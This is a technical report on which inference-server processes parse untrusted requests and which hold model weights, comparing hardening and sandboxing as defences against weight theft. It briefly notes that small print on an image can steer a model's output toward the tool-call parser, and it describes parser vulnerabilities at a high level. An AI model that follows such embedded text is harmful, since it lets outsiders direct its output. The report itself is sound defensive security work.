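# Input parsing code running in the same process as model weights

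## What an inference server parses, and which process holds the weights

A large language model is stored as a very large set of learned numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. To use a model, an operator loads the weights into one or more GPUs, the processors that do the model's arithmetic, and starts an inference server, which is software that accepts requests over a network and runs the model to answer them. Widely used inference servers include vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and the server that comes with llama.cpp.

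The model works only on numbers. Requests arrive as text, images, audio and structured settings, so the server has to convert them into numbers and then convert the model's output back into text. A parser is code that converts outside data into a program's internal structures. Here the term covers the tokenizer that splits text, the decoders for images, audio and video, the compiler for output grammars, and the code that extracts tool calls from the model's answer.

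Parsers are a common source of security flaws because they handle input from strangers in intricate formats. A flaw may let an attacker crash the server or, at worst, run their own code inside it. If that code runs in the process that holds the weights, the attacker can reach them. An operator can harden the parsers in place, confine them to a restricted process on the same machine, or move them to another machine. Choosing among these requires knowing which process currently parses each input and which holds the weights, and this varies between servers and between configurations of the same server.

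### One request, step by step

Suppose someone photographs a restaurant receipt in an expenses app and asks for the total in euros. The app sends the inference server a single chat request containing the conversation so far, the photograph, a JSON schema, and a tool definition. JSON is a common text format for structured data, and the schema specifies which fields the answer must contain. The tool is a currency converter that the app can run when the model calls it.

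The server first reads the HTTP request and parses its JSON body. Every byte comes from the sender, who on a public service can be anyone with an account. Even a well-behaved app mostly passes on what its users typed.

The chat template, a small program, then combines the messages and tool definitions into one long text, with markers to show who is speaking. The template normally ships with the model, so the server gets the messages from the sender and the program that arranges them from the model's publisher, both of whom are outsiders. The tokenizer then splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number in the model's vocabulary, which the publisher also supplies.

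The photograph goes instead to an image decoder, which unpacks the compressed file into a grid of pixels for the model's vision component. Someone other than the sender may have chosen the file's contents. Servers commonly let a request include a web address in place of the picture, and then whoever runs the website chooses the bytes. Even an attached file may have come from a third person, with the user forwarding it without thinking about it.

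The schema goes to a grammar compiler, which turns it into rules about which tokens the model may produce next. In the receipt example the app's developer wrote the schema, but the server cannot verify that, and on a public service any customer can send any schema. Tool definitions can take the same path. NVIDIA's *Combining Guided Decoding and Speculative Decoding*, a post by the TensorRT-LLM team and the developers of the grammar library XGrammar, uses as its motivating case a model that must produce function arguments in exactly the right form. The tokenizer and the image decoder finish processing the prompt before the model starts, but the grammar code runs again at every token of the answer.

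The model then runs and emits token numbers, a detokenizer converts them back to text, and a tool-call parser searches the text for a request to use the currency converter and extracts its arguments. The tool-call parser never receives the user's bytes directly, but an attacker can still influence its input because the prompt affects what the model writes. A user can ask the model to repeat a given string, and a line of small print on the receipt can do the same if the model follows it. An attacker has less exact control over this input than over an image file. Parsing is also awkward when the server streams its answer, because the parser has to handle tool calls that are only partly written.

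### What code inside a process can read

A process is a running program. The operating system gives each process its own address space, a private map of memory, and the hardware blocks attempts to read outside that map. This separation is called the process boundary. Libraries, plug-ins and threads (parallel strands of work) within a process all share the same map, so an attacker who takes over an image decoder can read whatever the rest of the program has loaded, including other people's prompts and any passwords or keys.

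The weights sit mostly in the GPU's own memory. A process that runs a model keeps a connection to the GPU open and can copy data in both directions through it. Attack code in the same process can use that connection to copy the weights out. "The process that holds the weights" therefore means the process that loaded them onto the GPU and can read them back.

Operating systems tie most file permissions to user accounts, and a server's processes normally all run under the account that started them. A process with no weights in its memory may therefore still be able to open the model's files on disk. Under some system settings, it may also be able to attach to a sibling process as a debugger does and read that process's memory. Splitting a server into processes usefully separates the parser's memory from the model's, but does not by itself prevent the parser from accessing the weights.

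### vLLM: six processes on four GPUs, two on one

vLLM's *Architecture Overview* lists three main kinds of process. The API server process handles HTTP requests, tokenizes text and loads media, with eight threads for media by default. The engine core schedules requests and manages the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that spares the model from recomputing the whole prompt for each new token. The GPU workers load the weights and run the model, one worker to a GPU. Throughput and the separation of concerns are the stated reasons for this split; security is not among them.

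A server that splits one model across four GPUs runs six processes: an API server, an engine core and four workers. A deployment that runs four copies of a model on eight GPUs, with two GPUs per copy, needs 17 processes: four API servers, four engine cores (one per copy), eight workers (one per GPU) and a coordinator that balances the load.

The receipt request crosses these processes in a fixed order. Gordic's *Inside vLLM*, which describes the code as of August 2025, traces a request from its arrival at the API server, which tokenizes the prompt and sends the result through a socket to an engine core. There an input thread decodes the message and queues it, the main thread schedules it and calls the model, and an output thread sends the resulting tokens back. *vLLM V1 EngineCore & IPC Architecture*, another reading of the code, places detokenization in the API server too and reports that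 the messages are encoded in msgpack, a compact binary format. The tool-call parser belongs to the chat endpoint, and Gordic places the endpoints in the server's main process, on the same side of the socket as the tokenizer.

"Same process" is therefore only partly true of vLLM. The JSON parser, tokenizer, media decoders and tool-call parser all run outside the GPU workers by default. An attacker who takes over the image decoder controls a process that handles every user's prompts but has no weights in memory. The engine core still parses the messages it receives from that process, the API server.

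When a model spans several GPUs, each worker also holds only a share of it. In vLLM's example, a model with 405 billion parameters has roughly 810 gigabytes of weights, and each worker loads about 50 gigabytes when the model is split over 16 GPUs. An attacker who took over one worker would find a sixteenth of the model in that GPU. This offers limited protection, since the workers all run the same software and load their shares from the same model files.

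The grammar compiler is an exception because it runs outside the API server. Gordic places it in the engine core, under a component called the Structured Output Manager, which passes each schema to a third-party library such as XGrammar. On a server with several GPUs, the engine core is still a separate process from the workers. A worker doesn't need to interpret the schema, because the grammar code supplies a finished mask, a string of bits that marks each token as allowed or forbidden. According to *vLLM V1 GPUModelRunner Deep Dive*, the worker's model runner applies this mask between the model's computation and the choice of the next token.

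The available descriptions of the single-GPU case differ. The formula in the *Architecture Overview* gives three processes: one API server, one engine core, and one worker. Gordic instead describes a component named UniProcExecutor that sits in the engine core and calls the worker directly. If that is right, the engine core process holds both the weights and the grammar compiler.

The source code supports Gordic's account. If the operator has not named a method for running workers, vLLM's parallel configuration module picks one, usually "mp" (multiprocessing) for more than one GPU and "uni" for a single GPU. The class behind "uni", in vLLM's executor module, creates a worker object and calls its `load_model` function directly, without starting a new process. Its health check is empty, with a comment that the executor is always healthy as long as it is running, which makes sense only if there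 is no second process that could die. According to Gordic, the multiprocessing executor instead launches a background process for every GPU and hands out work through a queue in shared memory.

On one GPU, `vllm serve` starts two processes instead of three. The tokenizer and the image decoder still run outside the process that holds the weights. The grammar compiler, which is third-party code that receives schemas from strangers, shares an address space with the code that loaded the weights. With only one GPU, that process holds the whole model rather than a share of it.

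This configuration is not unusual, because many models fit on one GPU and operators scale them by running more copies. For one of its load-balancing modes, the vLLM project tells operators of ordinary models to run independent instances, and reserves built-in data parallelism for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Eight independent instances on eight GPUs would have eight engine cores, each containing a complete model and a grammar compiler. With built-in data parallelism, the same eight GPUs would get separate workers, because the default depends on the number of GPUs across all copies. An operator with one GPU should also be able to get this separation by setting "mp" explicitly, since the code defaults to "uni" only when no one has chosen.

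vLLM can shrink further still. Besides the server it offers a Python interface for offline work, such as running a model over a folder of documents. Gordic begins with an example in which one environment variable keeps everything, tokenizer included, in a single process. Such a program listens on no network port, but the documents may well come from strangers.

### TensorRT-LLM and SGLang: the scheduler stays with the weights

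NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM divides work between processes at much the same point as vLLM. Its entry point is a Python class named LLM, which tokenizes the input and detokenizes the output. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* says this class also creates a dedicated worker process, the PyExecutor, on each rank, meaning each participating GPU. An older version of the class, in NVIDIA's *Source code for tensorrt_llm.llmapi.llm*, started its pool of workers only when there was more than one GPU. The *Architecture Overview* describes no exception for a single GPU.

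The older code shows what passes between the two sides. The LLM class runs the prompt through an input processor and gives the executor a list of token numbers. For models that read images, it can add an embedding, a set of vectors that represents the picture. According to a comment in the code, the input processor may need to modify the weights of a multimodal model, for instance to resize the table of vectors for its vocabulary, so in that version the component that parses images also has access to some of the weights. Clients can skip the tokenizer and send token numbers, but for image-reading models the class converts those numbers back to text and processes the text again, so sending numbers does not save the server any parsing.

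TensorRT-LLM runs its grammar compiler in the same process as the model weights at any number of GPUs, whereas vLLM puts grammar code and weights in separate processes when it uses several GPUs. NVIDIA describes TensorRT-LLM's compiler as CPU code that works within the executor's cycle, using third-party libraries. To combine it with a faster way of generating text, NVIDIA's engineers turned the grammar code into CUDA callbacks. These are ordinary CPU functions that NVIDIA's software calls when the GPU's queue of work reaches a given point, and they run inside the process that owns the queue.

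SGLang has a similar design. In Mintlify's *architecture overview*, the main process runs the HTTP server and the TokenizerManager, a subprocess called the Scheduler holds the weights, and another subprocess detokenizes. *Life of a Request in SGLang* quotes comments in SGLang's code that describe the same division, and adds that the processes communicate through ZeroMQ, the messaging library that vLLM also uses. With several GPUs, each GPU has its own Scheduler, and the diagram in *sglang lora deep dive* puts the model runner and its weights inside each Scheduler.

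SGLang thus has no counterpart to vLLM's separate engine core. Its scheduling code and weights share a process whether there is one GPU or eight, so the Scheduler handles any outside data in the same process as the model. This very probably includes grammar work, because XGrammar's *Integration with LLM Engine* instructs builders of inference servers to compile a grammar when its request arrives and compute a new mask within each decoding step, and in SGLang the Scheduler runs the decoding step. The tokenizer is easier to move to another process. Mini-SGLang, a smaller version of the system, runs it separately from both the API server and the engine, according to a description on Mintlify.

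### llama.cpp: one process for everything

llama.cpp is a C and C++ program for running models on anything from a laptop upward. llama.cpp's *llama-server Development Documentation* describes a server that does its work in threads. One dedicated thread owns the model and its state. Each incoming HTTP request gets a thread of its own, which parses the JSON, applies the chat template, tokenizes the text, and later follows the answer as it streams in to pick out tool calls and reasoning steps. Two queues connect the request threads with the model thread.

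This design divides the work almost as vLLM does. The maintainers require contributors to keep JSON and template code in the HTTP layer and to convert everything to native C++ types as early as possible. They do this for speed, since heavy work in the model's single thread would delay every other conversation. But threads share an address space, so in the default mode a memory error in the JSON parser or the image decoder occurs in the process that loaded the weights, and the queues do not protect against it.

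In a second mode, called router mode, a router process receives all requests and forwards each one to a server instance according to the model it names. The instances are child processes of the router, and the code in llama.cpp's *server-models.cpp* gives them an address that only the local machine can reach. This separates the models from each other, but each child is a complete inference server that parses the requests it receives in the same process as its own model. The router holds no weights, but it does little of the parsing, so router mode does little to separate parsing from the weights.

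### Where each component runs

The risk from parsing code depends on the language it is written in as well as the process it runs in. C and C++ leave memory management to the programmer, and a mistake can let crafted input overwrite memory and take control of the process. Python and Rust prevent most errors of this kind, but a Python server can still be exposed to them because Python programs hand heavy work such as image decompression to C or C++ libraries. llama.cpp advertises a server in pure C/C++, so the server's own code can contain these errors.

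Most of the four servers in the table already run the tokenizer in a separate process from the weights, and vLLM does the same with its media decoders. llama.cpp runs both in the process that holds the weights. The grammar compiler shares a process with the weights in three of the four servers, and also in vLLM when there is only one GPU.

| Server | Component | Language | Process | Weights in the same process? |
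|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | HTTP, JSON, chat template, tokenizer | Python, with compiled libraries | API server | No |
| vLLM | Image, audio and video decoders | Python over C and C++ libraries | API server | No |
| vLLM | Grammar compiler | Python over C++ (XGrammar) | Engine core | Several GPUs: no. One GPU: yes, by default |
| vLLM | Detokenizer, tool-call parser | Python, with compiled libraries | API server | No |
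| TensorRT-LLM | Tokenizer, image processing | Python, with compiled libraries | The process that runs the LLM class | No, though an older version could modify some weights there |
| TensorRT-LLM | Grammar compiler | Python over C++ (XGrammar) or Rust (LLGuidance) | PyExecutor worker | Yes |
| SGLang | HTTP, JSON, tokenizer | Python, with compiled libraries | Main process | No |
| SGLang | Grammar compiler | Python over C++ (XGrammar) | Scheduler (inferred from XGrammar's instructions) | Yes |
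| SGLang | Detokenizer | Python, with compiled libraries | Detokenizer subprocess | No |
| llama.cpp | HTTP, JSON, chat template, tokenizer, tool-call parser | C++ | The single server process | Yes |
| llama.cpp | Image decoder, grammar code | C and C++ | The single server process | Yes |

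## The case for keeping the parsers in the server and hardening them

An operator worried about parser flaws can keep the parsers in the server and make them harder to attack by limiting inputs, removing unneeded decoders, rewriting C and C++ code in safer languages, and installing fixes quickly. Maintainers of inference servers have mostly taken this approach without arguing for it, so the best evidence for it is in what they ship and document.

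Much of the appeal of keeping the parsers in the server is simplicity. A separate parsing program needs its own deployment, monitoring and updates, plus a secure channel to the server. vLLM's *Security*, the project's guide for operators, warns that traffic between the machines of a vLLM deployment is insecure by default. The optional gRPC interface, through which other programs can call the engine, has no authentication or encryption.

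Extra components also bring flaws of their own, so a service added in front of the model to protect it may become the easiest target. In October 2026 a critical flaw became public in LMCache, a cache layer that operators use with vLLM. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), attackers could run code without logging in if the operator had given LMCache's multiprocess server an address that other machines could reach. Gateways, which route requests to inference servers, have had similar problems. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 internet-facing installations of LiteLLM, the most popular open-source gateway. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key. The same research also found a way for a logged-in user to run code on the host as root.

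Keeping the parsers in the server also keeps caches local. vLLM can store a processed image so that a repeated request skips most of the processing. NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal* describes running vLLM inside Dynamo, NVIDIA's framework for running inference servers across many machines. There, a request can reuse a stored image only if it reaches the engine that stored it. Dynamo can also have one worker read the prompt and another write the answer, but the second worker then loads any video or audio again, so two workers parse the same untrusted file. NVIDIA designed this split for performance, not security, but it shows that dividing a server can increase the amount of parsing.

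Many attacks don't need to reach a parser. LMDeploy, an inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, used to fetch any web address that a request gave for an image, including addresses inside the operator's own network. An attacker could use the server to reach machines closed to outsiders, a technique known as server-side request forgery. The fix checks the address before any image code runs, and Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) confirms that the check refuses the internal addresses an attacker tried.

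### Limits on what reaches a parser

vLLM's guide contains the fullest set of such checks. The project presents the size limits as protection against running out of memory, and the table adds a judgement on whether each measure could also stop memory corruption, the kind of flaw that may let an attacker take control.

| Measure in vLLM | Default | Stops resource exhaustion? | Could it stop memory corruption? |
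|---|---|---|---|
| Size of one media download | 256 MB | Yes | Rarely, since a malicious file can be tiny |
| Size of a decoded image | 178,956,970 pixels | Yes | Only errors that need huge dimensions |
| Size of a compressed audio file | 25 MB | Yes | Rarely |
| Length of decoded audio | 600 seconds | Yes | Only errors that need very long audio |
| Memory for decoded audio | 256 MiB | Yes | Only errors that need very many samples |
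| Client-supplied embeddings, once expanded | 2 GiB | Yes | Only errors that need a huge array |
| Media arguments in a request | Refused | Yes | Yes, where a flaw depends on an unusual setting |
| Media-domain allowlist | No restriction until the operator lists domains | Yes, for linked files | Yes, if the listed sites carry only trustworthy files |

The limits overlap because compressed data can expand enormously. A small image file can decode to a huge picture, so vLLM checks the pixel count before it allocates memory. Audio needs two checks after decoding because the sample rate in a file's header can be wrong. For example, a file might contain 1.2 billion samples and have a false rate of 4 million samples a second in its header. Its duration would be calculated as 300 seconds, well inside the limit, but the samples would take up 4.8 GB at four bytes each. The separate memory cap catches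 this.

Some clients send ready-made embedding vectors in place of a picture or a prompt. These may come in a sparse format, which lists only the nonzero values and declares the overall shape. A payload of a few hundred bytes can therefore declare a shape that needs hundreds of gigabytes. vLLM compares the declared shape with the cap before expanding the data.

None of this does much against memory corruption, which usually depends on how a file is built, not how big it is. FFmpeg, a C library that much of the world's video and audio software uses, is an example. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SC8JK49A · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* reports that an 83-byte input could make FFmpeg's decoder for the Dirac video format write past the end of its buffer. That input is about three million times smaller than vLLM's download limit. Size limits do help when the bug is an arithmetic error that occurs only with enormous dimensions.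 Even then, the server has to parse the file's header to learn the dimensions, so the check can't protect against a flaw in the header code.

Refusing per-request media arguments probably hardens the server more than the size limits do. These arguments let clients change how the server loads, resizes and samples their files. vLLM rejects them unless the operator starts the server with an option that declares its clients trusted. The project's stated concern is excessive processor and memory use, but refusing the arguments also keeps attackers from reaching some rarely used code.

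An allowlist of media domains protects the server only to the extent that the listed domains can be trusted. The example in vLLM's guide includes Wikimedia's upload server and GitHub, which both host files uploaded by the public. The server also follows redirects by default, and a redirect could lead from a permitted site to a forbidden one, so the guide advises operators to consider turning redirects off. A client can also put the image's bytes in the request itself, which leaves no domain to check.

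Operators can also require an API key to keep out unauthorized users, but vLLM's built-in key protects only some paths on the server. The `/invocations` endpoint offers the same inference functions as the protected endpoints without requiring a key, and `/tokenize` is open too. The project therefore recommends a reverse proxy, a separate program that forwards only the requests the operator allows. This somewhat weakens the argument from simplicity, because a well-hardened vLLM server on a public network already requires two programs.

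Limits can also miss a code path. Ferris (2026) reports in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* that attackers without credentials could exhaust a vLLM server's memory through its support for one vision model, Nemotron-VL. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.2 until 0.25.0 fixed it. vLLM supports many models with their own image-handling code, and developers have to remember to add the check for each one.

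### Removing decoders

Removing unused parsers from a server prevents attacks through them, and most servers carry far more parsers than they use. FFmpeg's main library has decoders for hundreds of formats. JFrog's *PixelSmash* (2026) describes a critical out-of-bounds write in one of them, the decoder for a professional video editing format, and names vLLM among the projects that inherited it. Few people send such files to a chatbot, and anyone who builds FFmpeg from source can disable the decoder. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes another out-of-bounds write, in the decoder for On2's AVC audio format. Operators could just as easily do without that decoder.

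Dynamo goes further by leaving software video decoders out of NVIDIA's ready-made container images for running vLLM. These images accept only H.264 and H.265, two very common video formats, and decode both on the GPU with NVDEC, a dedicated decoding circuit. They cannot decode VP8, VP9 or AV1. Dynamo also rejects all image, video and audio files unless the operator has started the worker with a flag that permits them, which suits the many deployments that need only text.

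This removes the parser for every format except H.264 and H.265. For those two, it moves most of the parsing elsewhere, but not all of it. A video file is a container, such as an MP4, that holds one or more compressed streams. A hardware decoder takes a compressed stream, so software on the CPU, called a demuxer, still has to open the container and extract the stream. Demuxers also have a poor security record. In June 2026, an AI agent from the security startup depthfirst found 21 previously unknown flaws in FFmpeg, most of them memory overflows in parsers and demuxers, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent found 21 zero-days in FFmpeg for $1,000*.

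The stream then passes through NVIDIA's driver to the decoding circuit. NVIDIA requires the operator to grant the container the driver's video capability, which a server that doesn't process video wouldn't need. Dynamo can run a separate worker for encoding images, but even then it sends video to a worker that runs the language model, so the untrusted file ends up on a GPU that holds weights.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether this is safer than FFmpeg, because NVIDIA does not publish the source of its video libraries or firmware. A decoding circuit probably gives an attacker less to work with than an ordinary process does, since it has no files to open and no programs to start. But the formats are complicated in any implementation. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found flaws in FFmpeg's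 H.264 and H.265 decoders, among others. It also reports that the model could work out exploits for closed-source software, so keeping the source secret offers limited protection. Fixes are also more awkward to apply, because the driver belongs to the host machine, whereas an operator can replace FFmpeg by rebuilding a container image.

An operator who needs video still gains a good deal by cutting the number of formats from hundreds to two. The claim that hardware decoding leaves nothing to attack warrants caution.

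### Parsers in memory-safe languages

Developers can also keep a parser in the server but rewrite it in a language that prevents memory errors, usually Rust. In ordinary Rust, the compiler rejects code that might use memory after freeing it, and the program checks array accesses as it runs. If a hostile file makes the parser access element 5,000 of a 100-element array, the program stops with an error instead of reading or overwriting memory outside the array, so the attacker can at most crash the process.

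Tokenizers are the furthest along in the move to Rust. Hugging Face's tokenizers library is written in Rust, and vLLM calls it through a Python wrapper, according to the documentation of vllm-hb, a third-party rewrite of vLLM's core. vLLM now also has a Rust frontend, and version 0.26.0 adds video, audio and another tool-call parser to it, according to the release notes. Dynamo's default preprocessor is also written in Rust, but it lacks some tool-call formats, for which NVIDIA's *vLLM Chat Processor* directs operators to vLLM's Python code.

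Some grammar engines are written in Rust and others in C++. llguidance is a Rust library, and its developers at guidance-ai list vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and the Chromium browser project among its users. XGrammar is written in C++, and xgrammar-rs' *xgrammar 0.5.0* describes a Rust wrapper around it. Although the wrapper can prevent a Rust program from calling XGrammar incorrectly, a memory error could still occur inside XGrammar while it compiles a hostile schema.

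The choice of grammar engine matters more than it might seem, because grammar code often runs in the same process as the weights. On a server that supports both llguidance and a C++ engine, choosing llguidance removes a large piece of C++ from that process without changing the architecture. Of all the hardening measures, this may provide the most security for the least effort. Media decoders are harder to replace, since FFmpeg alone has roughly 1.5 million lines of C.

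Rust programs still have security flaws, including memory errors. Programmers can mark a block of code as unsafe and handle raw memory directly, which they sometimes must do to talk to hardware or a C library. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source projects. It includes an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, a Rust program that runs virtual machines, and a use-after-free error in a Rust source file of the network monitor Suricata. Carlini and colleagues describe a similar case in a virtual machine monitor they do not name. A mistake in an unsafe operation let code inside a virtual machine write out of bounds into the host process's memory. Their model could not turn this flaw into a working exploit.

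Rewriting a parser in a memory-safe language does not remove logic errors. Anthropic's dashboard also lists a flaw in gitoxide, a Rust implementation of the version-control system Git, that let a malicious repository run commands on the machine of someone updating a submodule. The flaw involved no memory error. LMDeploy's image loader had a logic flaw too, although it was written in Python, which is memory-safe, and ran as written. Memory safety does not prevent resource exhaustion either. A memory-safe decoder will still try to allocate the hundreds of gigabytes that a file specifies, so a Rust server needs size limits as much as a C++ one.

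### Whether patches arrive in time

The flaws that remain after all this have to be fixed before attackers use them, which can leave only hours. GitHub published the LMDeploy advisory in its main database on April 21, 2026, at 15:04 UTC. Sysdig, a security company, set up a decoy server running the vulnerable version and recorded the first attack 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared. No exploit code was public, but the advisory named the affected file and parameter and described the missing check. Sysdig argues that this is enough for a commercial language model to write an exploit.

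The attacker then spent eight minutes trying to reach the cloud provider's credential service, two databases and an administrative interface. Sysdig concludes that monthly patching is too slow, and says that over the previous six months it had repeatedly seen flaws in AI infrastructure attacked within hours of disclosure.

LMDeploy's repository published the advisory on April 18, so an attacker watching it had three and a half days rather than 12 hours. Sysdig's 12-hour figure starts from a later date because repository advisories are hard to search. The flaw also took far less skill to exploit than memory corruption in a decoder, since the attacker only had to supply a web address. An exploit for a media decoder would not necessarily appear as quickly. JFrog's researchers had to disable the randomization of memory addresses, a standard protection, before their FFmpeg exploit would run code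 reliably.

Some of Sysdig's advice supports hardening, because it works even on an unpatched server. Requiring a session token for Amazon's credential service defeats this kind of request, since the flaw gives an attacker no way to obtain the token. A firewall rule that lets the server contact only its model storage and logging systems blocks most of the rest. Patching was not an option for LMCache when its flaw became public, because no fix was available, so the only defence was to keep the vulnerable service off addresses that attackers could reach.

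More flaws are also being found, because AI systems have become good at finding them. Carlini and colleagues spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs of Claude Mythos Preview over FFmpeg's code. Among the results was a 16-year-old vulnerability in the H.264 decoder. FFmpeg divides a frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block of 16 by 16 pixels. In this table, 65,535 means that no slice owns the block, but a file could contain enough slices for one of them to receive that number. The decoder then treated an empty position beyond the edge of the picture as a real neighbouring block and wrote outside its buffer.

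Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw, according to Anthropic figures in PiunikaWeb (2026). A size limit would not have helped, because even a frame with a separate block for each of the 65,536 slices is only 4,096 pixels on a side, less than a tenth of what vLLM permits for a still image. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be difficult to exploit, but their wider search also found flaws in the H.265 and AV1 decoders. Two months later, depthfirst reported finding 21 FFmpeg flaws for about $1,000 and published code that demonstrates them.

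Supporters of hardening can fairly reply that the same tools speed up repair. Anthropic sent FFmpeg working patches along with its reports, and the project thanked the company for them. The Next Web reports that Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws found by Mythos in a single pass. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain the advantage in the long run, as they did with fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program random input. People worried that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but they are now a routine part of securing open-source software. If developers check new code with AI before they release it, many parser flaws should never reach a server.

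So far, repair lags well behind discovery. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. That share will rise, since many of the reports are recent. But Anthropic says human review is its bottleneck, and about 31,600 of the nearly 38,000 candidate flaws had not had outside review.

A patch to FFmpeg also takes time to reach an inference server. Someone has to build a new version of the package that contains FFmpeg, the server's maintainers may have to adopt it, and the operator has to install it and restart a machine that is busy answering requests. AI can shorten the first steps, but the last is up to the operator, and in the meantime attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw. An operator who patches within hours and has removed most decoders may accept that risk. If the operator patches monthly, it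 matters a great deal what else shares a process with the parser, which in llama.cpp's default mode includes the whole model.

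## The case for a restricted parsing process on the same machine

Hardening always leaves some flaws, and a restricted process, also called a sandbox, limits what an attacker gains from them. The operator runs the parser in its own process on the same machine, and the operating system denies that process the files, network connections and devices that parsing doesn't require. Login servers, phones and browsers have used sandboxes for years, so there is a record of how well they work.

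### Privilege separation and the Rule of 2

*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) is the standard account of the idea. It describes a rebuilt version of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines. The original server ran as the superuser, the account with access to everything, because it had to check passwords and open terminals for other users. The same process parsed packets from anyone on the internet, so a flaw in the packet code could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

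Provos and colleagues split the server into a small privileged process, the monitor, and an unprivileged child that handled all network traffic. Before login, the child ran under an otherwise unused user account, with an empty directory as its entire file system. To do anything privileged, it had to send a request to the monitor, which accepted only the few kinds of request that made sense at that stage of a login and shut down on receiving any other. The child could obtain a signature made with the server's private key, but no request would return the key itself.

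About two thirds of the code then ran without privileges, including the compression library zlib. The change altered 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000. The researchers checked the design against earlier flaws, including an integer overflow in the packet code and a bug in zlib. Either could have let a stranger become superuser without logging in, but the new design would have confined the attacker to the child process. The zlib bug is the closer parallel to an inference server's image libraries, because no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. OpenSSH later made privilege separation mandatory.

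A compromised child process could still open connections to nearby machines, use up processor time, or send malformed requests to try to exploit a bug in the monitor. A modern sandbox can block network access and cap resource use. The monitor still has to read the child's requests, so the code that reads them needs the most careful review.

Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, applies the same thinking to individual pieces of code in *The Rule Of 2*. Code may do at most two of three things: process untrustworthy input, use a memory-unsafe language, and run with high privilege. Chromium's security team will generally refuse a change that combines all three. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019.

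Chromium counts a process as highly privileged if it runs with the full rights of the user's account, and as low-privilege if it runs in a sandbox. It counts a Java class that only wraps a C++ image library as unsafe, because the underlying code is C++. By that standard, a Python wrapper around XGrammar's C++ code is also unsafe.

Nearly everything an inference server parses is untrusted, so the case for a restricted process depends on the parser's programming language and privilege. A process that holds the weights is clearly high-privilege. The table also treats vLLM's API server process as high-privilege. This is more debatable because the process has no weights in memory, but it handles every user's prompts, can open network connections, and normally runs under an account that can read the model files.

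| Parser | Server | Main language | Breaks the Rule of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON and chat template | vLLM | Python, some compiled libraries | Only where a compiled library is C or C++ |
| Tokenizer | vLLM | Rust | No |
| Image, audio and video decoders | vLLM | C and C++ under Python | Yes |
| Tool-call parser | vLLM | Python | No |
| XGrammar | vLLM on one GPU, TensorRT-LLM | C++ | Yes, in the process that holds the weights |
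| llguidance | Any server that supports it | Rust | No |
| All of its own parsers | llama.cpp | C and C++ | Yes, in the process that holds the weights |

A developer can fix a violation by changing the language or by lowering the privilege. Media decoders are the obvious candidates for lower privilege, since anyone is unlikely to rewrite all of FFmpeg. vLLM decodes video through the image library OpenCV, which, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565*, bundles its own copy of FFmpeg.

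Chromium's developers don't fully follow their own rule. They admit that the browser's network process on Windows is written in C++, handles a lot of hostile data, and has no sandbox by default. Another Chromium document says that giving each website its own network process would multiply the number of processes, and that the rule keeps some features from shipping.

### What happened on Android and in Firefox

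In 2015 researchers disclosed a series of bugs in libstagefright, the library that Android used to read media files. It ran in a single process called mediaserver, which could also use the camera, microphone, graphics driver, phone, Bluetooth and internet. Parsing a video file needs almost none of this access. *Hardening the media stack* (Austin and Vander Stoep, 2016) describes how Android 7.0 split up the process. The camera and Bluetooth audio went to separate services, and the parsers went into sandboxes with few or no permissions. An attacker who took over libstagefright could no longer reach the camera, microphone, photos or internet, and a filter limited which parts of the operating system's kernel the attacker could call.

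In 2019, Google moved software codecs, the programs that compress and decompress media, into a stricter sandbox. Vander Stoep and Zhang (2019) report that about 80% of the previous year's critical and high-severity media flaws were in these codecs.

A recent attack shows how much these sandboxes help. Project Zero (2026), Google's vulnerability research team, built an exploit for the Pixel 9 that required no action from the phone's owner. It began with a flaw in a Dolby audio decoder, which the phone ran automatically on incoming messages to transcribe them. The flaw gave the researchers control of the decoder's process but not of the phone, so they needed a second one. They found it in BigWave, the driver for a chip that speeds up AV1 video decoding. Project Zero explain that the sandbox had to expose this driver because decoders use the chip. Drivers run with the kernel's privileges, and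 the second flaw let the researchers read and write the kernel's memory.

The sandbox therefore forced the attackers to find another bug and write another exploit, which took about three weeks on top of eight person-weeks for the decoder. The Pixel 9 lacked the system-call filter that Android's standard code includes for the decoder process, and the researchers estimate that the filter would have added at least a month. The Pixel 10 has no BigWave chip, but in May 2026 Project Zero found that a different video driver was visible from the same sandbox.

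An inference server should therefore deny the decoder access to hardware drivers, especially GPU drivers. The operator should also test that each restriction is active, because a missing filter causes no visible fault.

Sandboxes can also make people slower to patch. Google lowered its severity ratings for codec flaws after the 2019 change, reasoning that the sandbox contained them, and initially rated both Pixel flaws as moderate. No Android phone received a fix for the Dolby flaw until 139 days after Project Zero reported it, though Project Zero also blames a Dolby advisory that played down the danger. Google now rates such decoder flaws as critical. An operator who installs a sandbox and then delays updates could lose much of the benefit.

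Firefox, by contrast, had parsers too small to justify a process each. The browser already ran audio and video codecs in a locked-down process, but Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) argues that nobody would do this for an XML parser, because every process takes memory and the surrounding code has to be reorganized to wait for replies. Mozilla instead adopted RLBox, a tool developed with two universities that confines a library inside the browser's own process. It started with one font library and in 2021 announced that it was extending RLBox to five libraries, which handle fonts, spelling, XML and the Ogg audio format.

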